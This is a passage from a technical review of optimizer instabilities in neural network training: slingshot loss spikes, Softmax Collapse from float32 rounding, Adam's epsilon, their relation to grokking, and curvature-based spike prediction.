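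In another test, they subtracted the average logit gradient from every class, so that the gradients again summed to zero. This also eliminated the spikes, but it does not isolate the effect of the feedback loop, because it also restores part of the correct class's missing gradient (a tenth of it with ten classes). A test with batch normalization directly before the last layer is more informative. The normalization removes the mean feature, and the network then stayed in Softmax Collapse at zero loss without spiking, so collapse seems harmless until something pushes examples back over the threshold. Apple's VGG network had slingshots despite using batch normalization because its normalization sat inside the convolutional layers and was followed by further ReLU layers.

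On CIFAR-10, spikes occurred in all five runs of each of four networks: a fully connected network, VGG11 with batch normalization, VGG11 without it, and a Vision Transformer. ResNet18 did not spike. Its δ kept falling quickly, which according to the theory would prevent exponential growth. This explanation is reasonable, but it was proposed after the exception was seen.

Two further experiments show why the step size matters:

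- When they switched from Adam to plain gradient descent at zero loss, with a learning rate of 100,000, a spike came at about the same epoch as with Adam. Gradient descent then diverged for good, while Adam recovered.
- When they trained VGG11 on batches of 256 images, about half the examples were in collapse after a million steps, but no spike occurred. The other examples still had gradients, which kept Adam's denominator from shrinking. The mean feature and the logits nevertheless grew rapidly.

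Rounding can therefore inflate the network without causing a spike. The spike also needs very long steps.

### A simpler version of the rounding account

Barron and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, followed up on this work in October 2026. They corrected the loss function itself. If L is the correct logit's lead over all the others combined, its gradient can take two forms:

```
standard:   1 / (1 + e^(−L)) − 1
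corrected:  −e^(−L) / (1 + e^(−L))
```

The two forms are equal in exact arithmetic, but only the standard form rounds to zero at large L. With the corrected form, slingshots disappeared in float32. This test is more direct than restoring the zero sum, because the corrected form gives the correct class its full gradient.

Their explanation does not need Numerical Feature Inflation. Once all the examples in a batch have collapsed, the gradients almost vanish and v decays. Weight decay, or the wrong classes' remaining gradients, then pulls a few examples back below the threshold, and Adam divides their gradients by a tiny denominator. The two explanations are compatible, because weight decay can bring examples back in some runs and feature drift can do so in runs without weight decay.

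Barron's group saw repeated spikes with strong weight decay. Thilak and colleagues had reported that weight decay eliminated the slingshot cycle but left training unstable. Some of that instability may have had the same cause as the spikes Barron's group saw.

With weight decay, we can also use the corrected loss to predict how far the lead, L, will grow. The gradient shrinks in proportion to e^(−L). Adam's step stays near its full size until the gradient falls to about ε, then shrinks until weight decay balances it. L should therefore level off near log(1/ε). The measurements are from a small Transformer trained on addition modulo 31.

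| Adam's ε | Predicted lead | Corrected loss, float32 | Standard loss, float32 | Standard loss, float64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-8 | 18.4 | 17.9 | 13.0 | 17.9 |
| 10^-12 | 27.6 | 27.4 | 15.1 | 27.4 |
| 10^-16 | 36.8 | 36.8 | 12.7 | 30.1 |

At the default ε of 10^-8, the predicted lead of 18.4 is just above the float32 threshold of 16.6, so the standard loss fails before the network reaches equilibrium. At 10^-7, the lead would stop at 16.1, below the threshold, and training settles without spikes. At 10^-16, the network reaches the float64 threshold of 36.7, and the standard loss fails in float64 too. Curvature alone can't easily explain why the point of failure depends on arithmetic precision. Without weight decay, the lead keeps rising past log(1/ε), which fits Apple's finding of slingshots at ε = 10^-7.

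The same paper separately demonstrates how Adam magnifies rounding errors. A student network started with an exact copy of its teacher's weights and was trained to match the teacher. The true gradient was zero, so the student's weights should not have changed. In bf16, rounding left a gradient of about 10^-3, and Adam drove the student away from the teacher until its accuracy fell. In float32, the leftover gradient was about 10^-8, which was still enough to cause a brief spike in the mismatch between the two networks.

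### Are slingshots a stability phenomenon after all?

Liu and colleagues argue that slingshots are not a form of the edge of stability. They trained a network with a hidden width of only 20 and saw loss spikes both early and late in training. In float64, the late spikes vanished but the early oscillations remained, which separates the two phenomena well, at least in that network.

Their theoretical argument is weaker. They prove that under cross-entropy loss the sharpness tends to zero as the network's predictions approach certainty, and conclude that training ends up far below the limit of 2/η. But Adam's stability depends on the preconditioned sharpness, whose limit at β1 = 0.9 is 38/η, as *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* derived. When v is close to zero, Adam divides by little more than ε, so the condition for the ordinary sharpness becomes

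```
sharpness < 38·ε/η = 38 × 10^-8 / 0.001 = 3.8×10^-4
```

This calculation is not in either paper. It means that a loss surface can look almost flat and still be too curved for Adam.

The sharpness could plausibly be that high when collapse begins. Liu and colleagues report features with a norm of about 100. At the float32 threshold, δ is about 6×10^-8, so the curvature with respect to the last layer's weights is at most about 2δ × 100², or 1.2×10^-3. That is three times the limit, but the true value may be much lower. Their proof also assumes that the network's derivatives stay bounded, but Numerical Feature Inflation makes the features grow exponentially.

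When Liu's group varied the learning rate from 10^-2 to 10^-5, smaller values made slingshots more likely. The curvature limit of 38ε/η suggests the opposite, since it rises as η falls. But the group attributes the result to small steps leading the network into sharper minima, so curvature is still part of their explanation. Sharpness also kept rising at small learning rates in the earlier edge-of-stability experiments with Adam.

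Most plausibly, rounding error triggers the slingshot and Adam's inflated step amplifies it, while curvature may affect how badly the weights overshoot. Measuring the preconditioned sharpness in matched float32 and float64 runs, just before the float32 run spikes, would test this. If the sharpness crosses the stability limit only in float32, rounding creates the instability. If it crosses in both, something else must be preventing the spike in float64.

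### Slingshots that rounding does not explain

The small network trained on the parity task also had slingshots under hinge loss. Softmax Collapse cannot occur there, because hinge loss has no softmax and is exactly zero once an answer is correct by a sufficient margin.

The sequence of events is otherwise similar. The network enters a region where the loss and its gradient are zero. Adam's momentum fades quickly and v more slowly, while AdamW's weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. Eventually the weights shrink so much that some answers lose their margin, and the gradient returns. If it has size g and both running averages have decayed to zero, the next step at β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999 is

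```
η × 0.1·g / √(0.001·g²) ≈ 3.2·η
```

If the next few gradients point the same way, the steps get even longer. Resetting AdamW's running averages shortly before a slingshot made the spike much smaller, which supports this explanation. This explanation would also account for why slingshots on this task required weight decay, which moves the weights back to the edge of the region.

Hinge loss has a flat region by design, and rounding creates a nearly flat one under cross-entropy. In both cases the gradient vanishes, Adam's denominator shrinks, and then the gradient abruptly returns. This sequence may describe what slingshots have in common better than rounding does.

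Adam's memory may not be essential, however, since Thilak and colleagues also saw slingshots at β1 = β2 = 0. The parity network did not reproduce these slingshots, but the two experiments differed in data, architecture and learning rate, so this does not show the original result was wrong.

With β1 = β2 = 0, Adam has no memory, but its step size can still change abruptly because each step is η·g/(|g| + ε). At ε = 10^-8, a gradient that rises from 3×10^-9 to 1.19×10^-7 lengthens the step from 2.3×10^-4 to 9.2×10^-4. Apple's paper gives ε for this experiment as both 10^-8 and 10^-6. At 10^-6, the step would be shorter but would grow about 35-fold. Rounding could therefore still trigger a slingshot without memory, but a delayed reaction in v could not amplify it. Repeating the experiment with the corrected loss would show whether rounding is involved.

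Deep linear networks are another gap, because Liu's group left them out of its otherwise close replication of Apple's experiments. The group's proof of exponential growth does not directly apply to them because it relies on ReLU features never being negative.

### Is attention entropy collapse related?

Attention entropy collapse also involves a softmax that puts almost all its weight on one option. According to Barron and colleagues, a softmax on its own has the same numerical bug as cross-entropy. Once one logit leads by more than the threshold, its gradient rounds to zero, but the gradients of the other logits do not. In bf16, this happens when the other positions still receive about 0.4% of the attention.

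Cross-entropy, however, collapses because the network has learned its training data and keeps gaining confidence. Attention can collapse early in training, while the network still makes many mistakes, if the query and key weights grow too large. Apple's temperature experiment destabilized training as early as epoch 10, whereas slingshots appear late in training. Barron's group tested its corrections on the loss at the network's output, not on attention entropy collapse, so a common cause remains speculative.

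## Do these instabilities improve generalization, and can they be predicted?

Slingshots could be useful even if they start with a rounding error. They usually occur together with grokking in float32 runs without weight decay, but this doesn't establish whether they cause any of the improvement in generalization. The evidence so far suggests that they help in some set-ups and hurt in others, and that networks can grok without them.

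### Evidence that slingshots help

Thilak and colleagues trained a 12-layer Vision Transformer on 10,000 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images at three learning rates, and noted when each run reached its highest test accuracy. The peak usually came after slingshots had begun, but some runs peaked before the first one. This comparison does not separate the effect of slingshots from the effect of training time, because a network that keeps improving slowly will also peak late, which is when slingshots happen.

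The timing is more precise in Liu and colleagues' modular division experiment, where test accuracy rose in steps, each accompanied by a loss spike, and reached 100% after 500,000 updates. They suggest that each spike pushes the network out of its current low-loss state, and that training may then find a flatter solution that generalizes better. Alternatively, Softmax Collapse, which is caused by rounding error, may have stopped the network from learning, and the spikes may only have restarted it.

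An experiment with 100 training runs on the parity task provides a better comparison. It compares the change in test loss across each slingshot with the change across equally long stretches of training without one, and with the change after artificial jumps. Each jump started just before a slingshot and was as long as the slingshot's, but went in a random direction.

| Event | Median log ratio of test loss, after to before | Change in test loss |
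|---|---|---|
| Slingshot | −0.438 | −35% |
| Equal stretch without a slingshot | −0.039 | −4% |
| Random jump of equal size | −0.369 | −31% |

The percentages assume natural logarithms. Slingshots showed a statistically significant difference from ordinary training but not from random jumps. Most of the benefit may therefore come from moving the network's weights away from their previous values, whatever the direction.

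Lower test loss also doesn't always mean higher accuracy. A network that has memorized its training data gives confident wrong answers on new examples, so making it less confident can lower its test loss even if it gets no more answers right.

### Grokking without slingshots

According to Prieto and colleagues, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that slingshots are not necessary for grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained one-layer Transformers to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of all pairs and strong weight decay. Consistently across five random seeds, the networks memorized the training pairs quickly, and their test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs.

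Nanda and colleagues also worked out how these networks add. The networks represent each number as a rotation around a circle, at a handful of frequencies, and combine the two rotations. Knowing this let the researchers measure how much of the mechanism a network had built at each point in training. The mechanism grew gradually, well before test accuracy jumped. The jump came while weight decay was removing the memorized solution.

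A sudden rise in accuracy can therefore happen without a sudden cause such as a loss spike. Applying the same measurements to a run with slingshots would show whether the general solution builds up between spikes or only during them.

Apple's own experiments also count against necessity. With weight decay and no slingshot cycle, the Transformer reached high validation accuracy on modular division much sooner. (The paper's main text describes this training as stable, although its appendix reports continued instability.)

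Thilak and colleagues also tried fixing the norms of the last layer's weights and input features, then dividing their product by a temperature. At a temperature of 0.25, the network generalized on division without visible instability. On subtraction, it generalized almost perfectly but became unstable very late in training. They concluded that keeping the norms from growing uncontrollably "may be the most important factor for improving generalization".

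Results from Prieto and colleagues weaken that conclusion. They trained networks with no weight decay and replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

```
s(x) = x + 1          if x ≥ 0
s(x) = 1 / (1 − x)    if x < 0
```

This version, called StableMax, prevents Softmax Collapse. A fully connected network trained on 40% of all pairs modulo 113 stayed at chance on new pairs with the ordinary softmax but grokked with StableMax. Its weight norm grew substantially as it grokked, so grokking doesn't require a bounded norm either.

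Computing the softmax in float64 helped less. With larger training sets, it delayed the collapse and let test accuracy rise higher than in float32. With the smallest set, the network still collapsed before it made any progress on new pairs. Eliminating slingshots by raising the precision therefore does not guarantee that a network will generalize.

Prieto and colleagues also offer an explanation for the long delay before grokking. Once a network has fitted its training data, most of each update makes the weights larger without changing their direction. In the output layer, the cosine similarity between the update and this scaling direction reached 0.9. Such updates leave the network's answers unchanged. An optimizer they call ⊥Grad removes this part of the gradient g before each step:

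```
g⊥ = g − ((w·g) / (w·w)) · w
```

where w is the vector of weights. With plain gradient steps modified in this way, a Transformer learned subtraction modulo 113 and reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations, with no long period of memorization first.

This suggests that slingshots and late generalization have a common cause. Growth along the scaling direction delays generalization and also increases the logits until they reach the rounding threshold where slingshots can start. The two would then tend to occur in the same runs even if neither caused the other.

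StableMax and ⊥Grad are mainly useful for understanding grokking. On ImageNet, StableMax reduced a standard image network's accuracy from 69.3% to 65.9%, while ⊥Grad left it almost unchanged at about 69%.

### When slingshots do harm

Barron and colleagues also measured test accuracy in their weight-decay runs on addition modulo 31. Only some of these runs had slingshots. The table gives the averages.

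| Loss | ε = 10^-8 | ε = 10^-12 | ε = 10^-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, float32 | 94.3% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Standard, float64 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.2% |
| Corrected, float32 | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Zero-sum gradients, float32 | 97.9% | 48.9% | 49.3% |
| StableMax, float32 | 97.3% | 95.6% | 97.3% |

At the default ε of 10^-8, the float64 runs grokked fully without slingshots, while the float32 runs kept spiking and ended with slightly lower accuracy. The corrected loss also made the network grok faster on all five random seeds. The gap in final accuracy is small, and the float32 results varied by about five percentage points between seeds. Some of the gap may depend on where in the cycle each run stopped.

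The fourth row shows that removing the spikes is not enough for good generalization. With 31 classes, the zero-sum correction restores only about 3% of the correct class's missing gradient. At small ε, the network's confidence stopped growing, and the network misclassified about half the test examples.

A single slingshot did much more damage in a network with neither weight decay nor layer normalization. On a² + b² modulo 97, with ε at 10^-16, the standard and corrected losses gave nearly the same results until test accuracy reached 61%, at about step 1,250. Then the standard run hit the float32 threshold and spiked, and its accuracy fell to 23%, while the run with the corrected loss went on to reach 85%. On a³ + b, a spike cut accuracy from 60% to 21%. An ε this small allows far larger steps than the default does, so spikes may do less damage under ordinary settings.

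These runs also show that a network can generalize without weight decay or slingshots. But test accuracy was already high early in training, so the runs are not a clear case of grokking.

Barron and colleagues suggest that slingshots seemed to help in Apple's experiments because of layer normalization, which rescales each example's features to a standard size. If the weights before this step double in length, the logits stay the same, but an update of a given size changes the weights' direction only half as much. Each slingshot lengthens the weights, so it acts as an unintended cut in the learning rate. This explanation is plausible, but their experiments cover only networks without layer normalization. Deliberately cutting the learning rate in a version of the Apple set-up without slingshots would test it.

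### Predicting a spike from curvature along the gradient

Preconditioned sharpness is an unreliable alarm because the loss often keeps falling after it crosses the stability limit. Bai and colleagues instead measure the curvature in the direction of the gradient. If g is the gradient and H the Hessian, one step of gradient descent changes the loss by approximately

```
−η·|g|² + ½·η²·(gᵀHg)
```

The first term is the expected improvement, and the second is the cost of overshooting. The loss rises when the second term is larger, which happens when

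```
gᵀHg / |g|² > 2/η
```

For example, a learning rate of 0.01 puts the limit at 200. If the loss has a curvature of 250 in one direction and 10 in another, the sharpness is already above the limit. But if only 1% of the squared gradient lies in the sharp direction, the curvature along the gradient is 0.01 × 250 + 0.99 × 10, or about 12, and the loss still falls. It rises only when the sharp direction accounts for more than 79% of the squared gradient.

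For Adam, Bai and colleagues rescale the Hessian by Adam's denominator and a momentum factor, which keeps the limit at 2/η instead of 38/η. The formula is then only a rule of thumb, because Adam steps along a running average rather than the current gradient. They also tried measuring curvature along Adam's actual update, but this curvature crossed the limit only after the loss had spiked.

In a two-layer network with 20 hidden units, Adam produced seven spikes. The preconditioned sharpness exceeded the limit at ten time steps, but spikes occurred only when the curvature along the gradient exceeded it too. The curvature along the gradient is therefore a more specific predictor, but it gives less warning. In the larger two-layer network, the preconditioned sharpness crossed the limit five epochs before the spike, while the curvature along the gradient crossed it only in the epoch of the spike.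 This fits the formula, which estimates whether the next step will raise the loss.

Small batches make the measurement noisy. In a Transformer with 10 million parameters, it sometimes crossed the limit briefly without a spike. Bai and colleagues therefore took the lowest of three consecutive values:

```
sustained value at step t = min(value at t−1, value at t, value at t+1)
```

This version matched all seven spikes in the run. But it uses the value from step t+1, so it can't be computed at step t, and it partly detects spikes that have already begun. The researchers also designed the rule after studying the spikes in the same run. A fair test would fix the rule in advance and count its false alarms and missed spikes on new runs.

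Their largest test used a language model with 187 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. They closely examined one of the run's several spikes, between iterations 14,250 and 14,400. The measure exceeded the limit as predicted, but one spike is not enough to show how reliable the measure is.

The amount of computation that monitoring requires is also uncertain. According to the paper's appendix, the method needs little computation because each measurement takes only one product of the Hessian with a vector, which software can compute without building the Hessian. But according to the paper's discussion of limitations, this kind of analysis remains computationally demanding for models well beyond 200 million parameters. These claims can both be true, since a single measurement may be practical while frequent measurements on large batches are not.

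### Which spikes are worth preventing?

A reliable alarm would still leave open whether to intervene. In a Transformer trained on 1,800 short sequences and tested on 200 others, Bai and colleagues found four kinds of spike:

- After a neutral spike, training and test loss both resume their earlier decline.
- A benign spike hits an overfitted network, and test loss then falls quickly.
- A malignant spike hits a network that already does well on both sets. Training loss recovers and keeps falling, but test loss stops improving.
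- After a catastrophic spike, neither loss recovers.

The curvature along the gradient exceeded 2/η in all four cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Test loss before the spike may be a better guide. A large jump can do a lot of damage to a network that already generalizes, as the fall from 61% to 23% shows, but little to one that has only memorized its data. Researchers would need to check this on many more spikes before using it to decide when to intervene.

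### Forecasts from settings and small models

Slingshots are simpler to predict, at least in small networks with weight decay, where comparing log(1/ε) with the float32 threshold before training shows whether they are likely. Without weight decay, researchers can track the share of examples in Softmax Collapse, as Prieto and colleagues did. A high share is a warning sign, but collapse does not always lead to a spike. Low attention entropy is similarly ambiguous.

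It would be more useful to find a large model's instabilities in a small model first. In 2023, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues proposed small Transformers as proxies for large ones. One instability they described is output-logit divergence, in which the average output logit falls rapidly toward negative infinity. They reported it in a model with only 2.4 million parameters at a learning rate of 0.1.

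Liu and colleagues could not reproduce this. They trained models with 19 million and 150 million parameters in PyTorch, then used the JAX code base named in the original paper. They suspect that the effect depends on running JAX on Google's TPU chips, or on details missing from the paper. Another group reported a successful reproduction in 2026, but when Liu's group ran that group's code, the behavior did not match exactly. These failures cast doubt on how general the effect is, but they don't show that the original observation was wrong.

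Liu's group found a different kind of logit growth in a language model with 110 million parameters. Softmax Collapse did occur, with about 4,000 of 130,000 tokens having a loss of exactly zero at each training step. Many were highly predictable, such as "org" in "example.org". Yet computing the loss in float64 made the logits grow more. After 100,000 steps, the mean logit was 183 with a float32 loss and 498 with a float64 loss. Float64 had the opposite effect in the image classifiers, so extrapolating from them would have led to the wrong prediction.

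The researchers attribute the reversal to word frequencies. The classes in their image datasets are equally common, whereas a few tokens make up much of ordinary text. Training on text can therefore make the average output vector large even without rounding errors. This average and the features then grow in the same direction, which raises the logits. Rounding errors push the two in opposite directions, which partly cancels the growth. Removing the average output vector stabilized the logits.
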